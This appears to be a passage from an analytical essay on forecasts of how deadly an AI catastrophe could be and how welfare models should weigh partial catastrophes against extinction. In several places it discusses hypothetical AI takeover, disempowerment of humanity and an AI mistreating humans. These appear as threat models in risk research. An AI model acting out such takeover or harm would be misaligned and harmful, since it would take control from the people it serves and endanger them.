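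Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts for points, has a similar set of questions called the Ragnarök series. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, by the series' creator, summarises the answers. The series also defines a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of people within five years, but its threshold for "near extinction" is a 95% fall in population within 25 years, which could leave 400 million people alive.

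Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives the share of catastrophes that leave almost nobody alive. All these forecasts are about AI and cover the period to 2100.

| Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction or near extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Metaculus, June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
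| Metaculus, September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |

The tournament's ratios are well under one half, so both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. The experts' ratio is close to Greenblatt's estimate that one takeover in four would cause extinction, and far below Levin's 29 in 37, although the three estimates are conditional on different events. A graph of the experts' forecast might still rise at extinction, because 3 percentage points fall on that one outcome while the other 9 are spread over a wide range of death tolls. But catastrophes with survivors are, in total, three times as likely as extinction in that forecast.

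The ratio doesn't show how many people die in the disasters that stop short of extinction. Those 9 points could all belong to disasters that kill 15% of people, or to disasters that kill 99%.

Metaculus forecasters gave an AI catastrophe about a 50% chance of ending in near extinction. In 2023, they put that chance at 2% for a catastrophe caused by nuclear war and 5% for one caused by engineered pathogens. So, like Levin, they saw AI catastrophes as unusually likely to be total.

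However, their ratio has been very unstable. Metaculus also asks directly whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the population by 95% or more. The median was 68% when 226 people had answered Tamay's question. The *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) on Metaculus shows 30%, with 309 forecasters. Different people also answer different questions in the series. On whether AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe, 468 people have made forecasts, many more than have forecast how deadly an AI catastrophe would be.

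The scoring may also distort the answers. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is to give extinction the lowest possible probability, since nobody will be around to collect points if it happens. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* replied that by 2100 forecasters will almost certainly be dead or no longer care about their points. That removes the incentive to game the scoring, along with much of the incentive to forecast carefully.

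Dividing one median by another can also mislead. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 1%, 1% and 18%. The medians are 10% and 1%, so the ratio is 10%. But the forecasters' individual ratios are 100%, 10% and 90%, so two of the three think a catastrophe would be at least 90% likely to kill everyone. The tournament's low ratios are therefore stronger evidence about the groups as a whole than about what a typical member believed.

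### Where worried and sceptical forecasters agree

The most detailed forecasts of intermediate outcomes come from a small follow-up study. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading and debating, and gave probabilities for a list of outcomes that couldn't overlap. The bad outcomes were three kinds of extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

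| Median forecast for 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Very low wellbeing because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Any of the bad outcomes, including those not listed here | 35% | 7.6% |

The three kinds of extinction add up to about 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the sceptics, though these totals are rough because medians don't strictly add up. Extinction therefore makes up about 44% of the bad outcomes the concerned group expected and less than 1% of those the sceptics expected. Even the concerned group expected more than half of bad outcomes to fall short of extinction.

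The groups' forecasts for extinction differed by a factor of more than 250. Their forecasts for all other bad outcomes combined were about 19.5% and 7.5%, which differ by a factor of less than three. A planner who doesn't know which group to trust can therefore be more confident about the chance of these other outcomes than about the chance of extinction.

More than half of the sceptics' 7.6% is for misuse that leaves people miserable but might kill very few of them. Such outcomes could be close to survival in terms of deaths, but they would be a severe loss in terms of how well people live.

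The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%, so doubts about powerful AI don't explain the sceptics' low figure for extinction. One of the main disagreements between the two groups was whether killing every human would still be difficult for such an AI. Some sceptics expected AI to cause a collapse of civilisation from which humanity would recover.

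Rosenberg and colleagues studied only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. The concerned participants were recruited through effective altruists and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The results show that some serious forecasters on both sides see a substantial chance of outcomes between the extremes, but not how common that view is.

### The expert panels of 2026

The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, which asked about an AI catastrophe using the same 10% threshold as the tournament. The experts considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

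| AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the 5% chance by 2050 is less than a tenth of the 62% the same experts gave a far smaller AI disaster. This fits a long tail, at least up to a death toll of 10%.

The published forecasts don't distinguish a disaster that kills 11% of people from one that kills everyone. If extinction still made up 25% of the chance of catastrophe, as it did in the tournament experts' 2022 forecasts, the 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 would consist of 2.5 percentage points for extinction and 7.5 for lesser catastrophes. But the 2022 ratio may not apply to the AI of 2026. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

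In the study of 24 risks, Saeri and colleagues came closer to asking for a full distribution. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw other experts' reasons and could revise their answers. For AI with dangerous capabilities, they gave the catastrophic level an average probability of 21.5% if nobody took additional measures, and 12% with practical, cost-effective ones. They also put substantial probability on the middle levels.

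This middle is very far from half of humanity. According to the definitions from MIT FutureTech, the second-highest level stops at a million deaths, and the highest covers everything from there to an existential threat. A million people are 0.0125% of the population, so four of the five levels fit into the first eight-thousandth of the death-toll scale. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would get the same answer as extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters who used a threshold of 800 million deaths put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%. (Their own top level doesn't require any deaths, because the instructions told experts to go by the worst kind of harm.)

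### Two camps are not two peaks

Combined survey answers can also form two clusters of outcomes simply because the respondents disagree. Suppose one forecaster is certain that AI will kill nobody and another is certain that it will kill everyone. Their average gives a 50% chance to each outcome and no chance to anything in between, even though neither forecaster thinks both outcomes are possible.

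Averaging can also hide peaks. In this invented example, each forecaster sees two possible death tolls, but they disagree about the higher one.

| Forecaster | Nobody dies | 25% die | 50% die | 75% die | Everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Average** | 60 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

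Every forecaster has two peaks, and the average has only one. The averages in Saeri and colleagues' study could hide the same thing.

Some evidence suggests that AI experts fall into two camps. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 of them how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Answers tended to go together, so people who agreed with that statement were also more likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the view of AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Growiec and Prettner cite the study when they choose their probabilities of doom, and describe the camps as polarised.

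Field's clusters are groups of correlated beliefs, and beliefs can correlate without people falling into separate groups, just as height and weight correlate without people dividing into the large and the small. Some of the correlations are weak, as Field counts values as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The sample may also have exaggerated the contrast, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme Field belonged to.

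The camps, if they are real, disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who sees AI as an uncontrollable agent could still expect it either to kill everyone or to take over and leave most people alive. A planner who gave equal weight to a camp that expected prosperity and one that expected extinction would reasonably have a forecast with two peaks. Those peaks would come from the planner's uncertainty about which camp to believe, and better evidence could remove one of them.

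A middling probability of catastrophe does not imply a middling outcome. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that adapted Grace and colleagues' question about extinction or severe disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the original survey. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and the question and the answer format were slightly different. Someone who answers 50% might expect either prosperity or extinction, with nothing in between. If a graph of such answers had a single hump in the middle, it would show that people agreed on the chance of disaster, not that they expected a partial one.

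### Peaks made by the answer categories

The way a poll groups its answers can create peaks as well. A LessWrong user saw many answers at both ends of an informal poll about the chance that AI causes human extinction, and concluded that opinion was strongly bimodal. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the end categories were open-ended and so would collect more answers than the bounded middle ones even if opinion had a single peak.

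The commenter measured opinion in *log-odds*,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is someone's probability of extinction. On this scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as large as the step from 10% to 1%, and the scale has no end in either direction. The commenter found the results consistent with an ordinary bell curve centred on −2.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%, with a standard deviation of about 5. Sorting that curve into five categories gives these shares:

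| Chance of extinction | Under 1% | 1–10% | 10–50% | 50–90% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers | 34% | 19% | 17% | 13% | 17% |

The shares fall and then rise again, although the underlying curve has one peak.

Whether opinion has a single peak depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, the same curve has a peak at each end, because that scale squeezes all the very confident answers into a small space. Anyone making a claim about peaks in opinion should therefore state the scale, as with claims about severity.

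Wide categories at the ends of a scale can also hide how answers to questions about outcomes are distributed. "More than a million deaths" covers nearly the whole range of possible death tolls, and even "more than 10% of humanity" covers nine-tenths of it. A tall bar for either category could contain a cluster at extinction, a cluster at 15% of humanity, or no cluster.

### The question nobody has asked

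To find out whether forecasters expect a gap in the middle, researchers would have to ask each one for a full probability distribution of the death toll, assuming that someone builds superintelligence. Without that assumption, the chance that nobody builds it adds to the peak at zero. They could ask, "If someone builds superintelligence, what share of the people then alive will AI kill in the following 50 years?" Respondents could divide 100 points among "nobody," "everyone," and narrow ranges in between. Extinction needs its own category because combining it with a 95% death toll would hide one of the differences in dispute. The survey would also need separate questions about survivors' living standards and the long-run value of the future.

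The Forecasting Research Institute has already used this format for another subject. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists divided their probability among levels of AI's impact on society by 2040. On average, the experts gave 35% to an impact like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture, and 11% to one like the rise of humans. The institute also reported which level each person thought most likely. Among experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who chose the electricity level rose from 38% to 53%. The average alone could not have shown that many individual forecasts also peak at that level.

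For deaths, researchers would need to count how many people's own distributions dip in the middle and rise again at extinction. They would also need to test more than one wording. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

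## When a model can use a single extinction probability

A planner who has only one decision to make, whether or not to build a powerful AI, doesn't need to know if there is a gap between survival and extinction. The average loss is enough. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability $p$ and destroys a share $L$ of $W_{AI}$, the welfare that successful AI would bring. Expected welfare is then

$$(1-p)\,W_{AI} + p\,(1-L)\,W_{AI} = (1-pL)\,W_{AI}$$

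If a catastrophe has probability $p$ and destroys an average fraction $L$ of welfare, expected welfare is $(1-pL)W_{AI}$, where $W_{AI}$ is welfare without a catastrophe. If the only danger were a chance $q$ that everyone dies, expected welfare would be $(1-q)W_{AI}$. The two are equal when $q = pL$. This product is the *extinction-equivalent probability*, the chance of extinction that would reduce expected welfare by as much as the catastrophe does. For example, a 20% chance of losing a quarter of all welfare is equivalent to a 5% chance of extinction.

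If there are several kinds of catastrophe, the planner multiplies each one's probability by its loss and adds up the results:

$$q = \sum_i p_i L_i$$

For a given average loss, the shape of the distribution doesn't affect $q$. A forecast with two sharp peaks and a forecast with a long tail give the same $q$ if their average losses are the same, so the planner should make the same choice under either.

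Here is the calculation for 100 equally likely futures. The third column counts only deaths. The last column also assumes that people who lose control of their future lose a tenth of their wellbeing.

| Outcome | Futures | Loss from deaths | Loss from deaths and lost control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperity | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Misuse disaster killing 1% | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Failed takeover killing 10% | 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
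| Takeover killing 30% | 4 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Extinction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Extinction-equivalent probability** | | **2.8%** | **5.1%** |

At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. This planner would build the AI if only deaths mattered, but would refuse if loss of control reduced people's wellbeing by a tenth. Someone who entered the 1% chance of literal extinction into the model would not notice that the decision was close.

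The baseline for losses has to be the welfare that successful AI would bring, not today's welfare. Suppose the "catastrophe" is only that the AI boom collapses at once and everyone goes on as if nobody had built AI. Welfare is then $W_0$, and the loss is $1 - W_0/W_{AI}$, which is also the formula for the largest acceptable risk. For this planner the loss is 4.9%, so even a certain collapse would be just acceptable. This makes sense because people would be no worse off than if they had never tried to build AI.

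### Putting a price on a catastrophe

The share of people killed is an obvious measure of $L$ when deaths are the only harm. The right value of $L$ is much less clear for a future in which everyone is alive and comfortable but AI makes all the important decisions.

Health economists have a similar problem when they compare illnesses that don't kill people. One of their methods is the *standard gamble*. *Standard gamble* (2016), a glossary entry from the York Health Economics Consortium, gives an example in which a person chooses between living for ten years with an illness and taking a gamble between ten years in full health and immediate death. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at a 75% chance of survival, a year with the illness is worth 0.75 of a healthy year.

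The same method can assign a value of $L$ to a catastrophe. The planner compares guaranteed disempowerment with a gamble between a fully successful future and immediate extinction. If the planner finds them equally good when the gamble has a 10% chance of extinction, disempowerment has an $L$ of 0.10.

The method relies on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Its independence axiom allows a planner to replace any outcome in a gamble with another gamble that is equally good. A planner who considers disempowerment as bad as a 10% chance of extinction can therefore treat a 5% chance of disempowerment as a 0.5% chance of extinction (5% × 10%).

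Some people would object to the numbers but not to the method. Someone who thinks extinction is fifty times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, rather than ten times, can set $L$ at 0.02 instead of 0.10, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. (The growth model itself would then need a different welfare formula, because Jones's simply adds people up.)

A planner who rejects the independence axiom has a deeper disagreement. YHEC warns that the standard gamble assumes people have no bias towards outcomes that are certain, and that people may struggle to interpret complex probabilities. Both problems would be worse for a question about human extinction than for one about a hip problem. If planners give extra weight to certainty, they may value a catastrophe differently when it is certain than when it has a 5% chance of happening.

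A planner should also convert each outcome into value before averaging. Suppose the planner values the square root of total welfare, so each additional loss matters more than the last. Losing half of total welfare then has an $L$ of $1 - \sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.29. A 20% chance of that loss is equivalent to a 5.9% chance of extinction, rather than the 10% found by multiplying the probability by the share of welfare lost.

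### Using an extinction forecast instead

People often put a forecast of literal extinction into the model and leave out other catastrophic outcomes. How much this matters depends on whose forecast they use.

Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive remnant, and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people. If those partial disasters kill half of humanity on average, they add 4 percentage points to expected deaths. The extinction forecast then accounts for 29 of the 33 points, or 88% of expected deaths. That share would be 97% if the partial disasters killed a tenth of people on average, and 80% if they killed nine-tenths. Leaving them out would change a decision only if it was already close.

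Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that an AI takeover has about a 25% chance of causing extinction but would kill about half of humanity on average. An extinction forecast therefore leaves out about half of the expected deaths. Both figures assume a takeover happens, so the planner must multiply them by the chance of one. If that chance is 15%, the risk of extinction is 3.8% and the extinction-equivalent probability is about 7.5%, before counting any harm to the survivors. Jones's cutoff of 4.9% is between the two, so the planner would build the AI if they used the extinction forecast but not if they counted all the deaths.

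A forecast that gives probabilities only for death-toll thresholds still sets limits on the extinction-equivalent probability, $q$. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, including 3% for extinction. Weighting each catastrophe by the share of people it kills puts $q$ between 3.9%, if the lesser ones kill just over a tenth of people, and close to 12%, if they kill nearly everyone. A cutoff of 4.9% falls inside that range, so the forecast can't establish whether $q$ is above or below it.

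Partial losses matter most to a very cautious planner. In their main case, Growiec and Prettner find that society should tolerate at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. A 5% chance of losing 10% of welfare is equivalent to a 0.5% risk of extinction, which exceeds that limit and is alone enough to rule out the AI. A planner who was sure that extinction was impossible, and so entered zero, would accept the AI.

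Treating a broader forecast as an extinction forecast causes the opposite error. Scribner points out that some estimates of *p(doom)*, the chance of an AI catastrophe, cover more than extinction. Growiec and Prettner compare their 0.28% with published p(doom) figures that often exceed 10%. They say in a footnote that p(doom) typically refers to extinction, but their formula for it includes permanent disempowerment. If someone's 10% referred entirely to a takeover that killed no one and reduced people's welfare by 1%, the extinction-equivalent probability would be only 0.1%, and the AI would pass the test.

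*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows how easily the two meanings can merge. Its interactive model, based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, combines several probabilities into one chance of "existential catastrophe". In the last step, an AI that has taken over destroys humanity's potential or severely curtails it. The median estimate among the experts who reviewed Carlsmith's report was 9.15%. To use this figure, an economist would first need to know how much welfare people would have left in the futures where their potential was only curtailed.

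The experts' estimates varied so much that any expected utility based on combining them may not be credible, according to the article. Extinction-equivalent probabilities don't remove this problem, and the planner should calculate each expert's separately before averaging them. Suppose one expert gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy 10% of welfare, and another gives a 40% chance of one that would destroy 90%. Their extinction-equivalent probabilities are 0.2% and 36%, which average 18.1%. If the planner instead averages the probabilities and the losses separately, then multiplies the averages, the result is $0.21 \times 0.5$, or 10.5%. This is too low because the expert who thinks catastrophe is more likely also thinks it would be worse.

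### Losses that depend on the model

Economists usually run a growth model many times with different assumptions about risk aversion, growth and discounting. Extinction destroys all future welfare in every run, but the share destroyed by a partial catastrophe may differ between runs, so economists can't always calculate $q$ once and use it in every run.

The rows below describe a disaster that permanently halves everyone's consumption but kills nobody. The first three use Growiec and Prettner's utility function and 3% discount rate, with consumption starting at ten times subsistence. (Their published tolerances imply a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence.) The last two use Jones's value of life and an effective discount rate of 2%.

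| Share of welfare lost when consumption halves | Log utility | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times subsistence, no growth | 30% | 11% | 3.0% |
| Ten times subsistence, 30% growth continues | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Ten times subsistence, growth drops from 30% to 1.75% | 82% | 12% | 1.8% |
| Jones's value of life, no growth | 12% | 17% | 25% |
| Jones's value of life, 10% growth continues | 6.3% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

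With no growth and log utility, the loss in the first row is $\ln 2 / \ln 10$, or 30%. At 30% growth, consumption doubles every 2.3 years, so halving it forever only puts people 2.3 years behind where they would have been. The loss is then

$$\frac{\ln 2/\rho}{\ln 10/\rho + g/\rho^2} = \frac{23.1}{410.1} \approx 5.6\%$$

with $\rho = 0.03$ and $g = 0.3$. But if the disaster also ends the boom, the loss rises to 82%, because most of the welfare in this version comes from growth that no longer happens.

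Higher risk aversion makes the loss smaller in the first row and larger in the fourth. On the subsistence scale, higher risk aversion puts people closer to the ceiling on utility, where halving their consumption hardly affects them. Jones instead holds the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, so higher risk aversion makes a fall in consumption more painful without starting people any closer to the ceiling. In the last row, growth quickly carries people back up towards the ceiling, so higher risk aversion makes the loss smaller again. A planner who used one model's loss in the other could therefore be badly wrong.

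The largest acceptable risk also changes with the scale. At a risk aversion of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% would rise to about 20% if consumption started at ten times subsistence. At their implied starting point, permanently halving consumption lowers welfare by only 0.03% when 30% growth continues, so their planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause this. Welfare would fall by 10% only if consumption fell by a factor of about 17,000, to less than three times subsistence. In that version of the model, it is much easier to imagine deaths causing a 10% loss than poverty causing it.

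Even the loss from deaths depends on how the planner counts people. Growiec and Prettner describe a general welfare function that multiplies utility by $N^\nu$, where $N$ is the population and $\nu$ runs from 0 to 1. If a disaster kills a share $d$ of people, permanently reduces the population by that share, and leaves the survivors living as well as before, the loss is

$$L = 1 - (1-d)^\nu$$

When $\nu$ is 1, the planner cares about total welfare, and killing half of humanity removes half of the value. When $\nu$ is 0.5, it removes 29%. When $\nu$ is 0, the planner cares only about average welfare, and deaths don't lower the value until the last person dies. A binary term is then exactly right for deaths, however widely the death toll varies, but few people would accept that deaths short of extinction don't matter.

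The date of the catastrophe matters as well. Forecasts often give the probability of an event by 2100, while a growth model may assume that extinction comes on the first day. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, but about a 1.2% risk of extinction after 50 years. At a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, only 22% of welfare comes after the first 50 years, so a 1.2% risk of losing it is an expected loss of about 0.27%. (The small remainder is a 0.003% immediate risk that they also include in this case.) Extinction can therefore be a partial loss in a model that discounts the future. With log utility and 30% growth, 38% of welfare would come after the first 50 years, so the later extinction would be worse.

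### Policies that change what is lost

A model can use a single extinction probability to compare building AI with not building it, but that number can mislead a planner choosing among several policies. The planner needs a separate extinction-equivalent probability for each policy, because a policy may change how good or bad the outcomes are as well as how likely they are.

MacAskill and Assadi separate these effects in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let $P$ be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and $K$ the expected value of the future if people avoid it. Compared with a baseline $b$, a policy $x$ changes expected value by

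$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

They call the first term the policy's *existential impact*, which comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second its *trajectory impact*, which comes from making the other futures better.

Their example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also make societies more alike and lock in more authoritarian control, which would reduce the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. If the value of the future is otherwise 1, the world government's impact is

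$$(1 - 0.99) \times 1 + 1 \times (0.95 - 1) = 0.01 - 0.05 = -0.04$$

A planner who looks only at extinction would choose the world government and make the future 4 points worse. If the planner calculated $q$ for each option, they would compare 1% with 5% and reject the world government. It would be worth having only if it reduced the value of the future by less than 1%.

MacAskill and Assadi's formula gives catastrophe a value of zero. That leaves out policies that would help survivors, such as stockpiles of medicine and food. If $D$ is the value that remains after a catastrophe, the full change is

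$$(P_x - P_b)(K_b - D_b) + P_x(K_x - K_b) + (1-P_x)(D_x - D_b)$$

The last term is the gain from making catastrophes less severe. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an engineered epidemic that would kill 40% of people, and that stockpiles would reduce the death toll to 10%. The stockpiles don't affect the chance of an epidemic or the value of other futures, so the first two terms are zero. The last is $0.05 \times (0.90 - 0.60)$, or 1.5 points. Halving the chance of the epidemic would gain the planner only 1 point. In a model where the only catastrophe is extinction, the stockpiles would appear worthless.

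### Survivors who can choose again

Survivors of a lesser disaster can change course, which nobody can do after extinction. The loss from a lesser disaster therefore depends partly on what the survivors do next.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has a hidden fault that would destroy 10% of the remaining welfare in every decade of use. If people stop using the AI after the first disaster, the expected loss is $0.10 \times 0.10$, or 1%. If they keep using it for five decades, the fault, if present, destroys 41% of welfare, so the expected loss is 4.1%. Both figures leave out discounting and whatever people give up by stopping. At a risk aversion of 3, Jones's planner accepts a risk of up to 1.9%, so the right decision today depends on whether people would stop later.

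Survivors won't necessarily choose well. A disaster could start a war or weaken the governments that would have to control the AI, making another disaster more likely. People who survive a successful takeover may have no control over what happens next, so a planner can use a fixed loss more safely for that outcome than for a failed takeover.

The possibility of waiting also makes one number insufficient. Suppose that two planners both put the extinction-equivalent probability at 5%, just above a cutoff of 4.9%. One is sure that it is 5%. The other thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, and expects research to reveal which within five years. Neither should build the AI today. But the uncertain planner should consider waiting, because there is an even chance of learning that the AI is safe enough. If waiting cost nothing, expected welfare would be

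$$0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.5 \times 0.951 = 0.975$$

as a share of $W_{AI}$, compared with 0.951 for never building it. The option to wait is worth up to 2.4% of $W_{AI}$, minus the cost of the delay. It would be worth nothing to the planner who is already sure.

Jones suggests delaying AI for as long as people can still make it safer, and using calculations like his once they can't. Houlden's extension, *'The AI Dilemma'*, includes pauses before the decision, but its results were sensitive to errors in the code. According to a correction in August 2025, the code for finding the best pause had returned pauses that were better than those of similar length but not the best overall. With the corrected code, the best pause is longer than zero in some cases.

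### Outcomes worse than extinction

The scale used so far gives extinction a loss of 1, but some futures could be worse. MacAskill and Assadi imagine one in which all the solar system's resources support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering.

A future worse than extinction has an $L$ greater than 1. The formula still works if the chance of that future is small. For example, a 1% chance of a future with an $L$ of 5 is equivalent to a 5% chance of extinction. But a 30% chance of the same future would be equivalent to a 150% chance of extinction, which is impossible. Expected welfare would be below zero, which is worse than certain extinction, so no probability of extinction could represent it.

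Forecasts of deaths leave out fates worse than death in which people stay alive. Greenblatt, in notes for Redwood Research, allows for such fates, for example if an AI mistreated humans to threaten someone who cared about them. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely, but even a small chance of a very bad fate could add more to the average loss than a larger chance of an ordinary death.

A planner who tried only to prevent extinction could also make the wrong choice. Suppose a safeguard would turn a 1% chance of a future with an $L$ of 5 into a 1% chance of painless extinction. The probability of extinction would rise by one percentage point, but the extinction-equivalent probability would fall from 5% to 1%.
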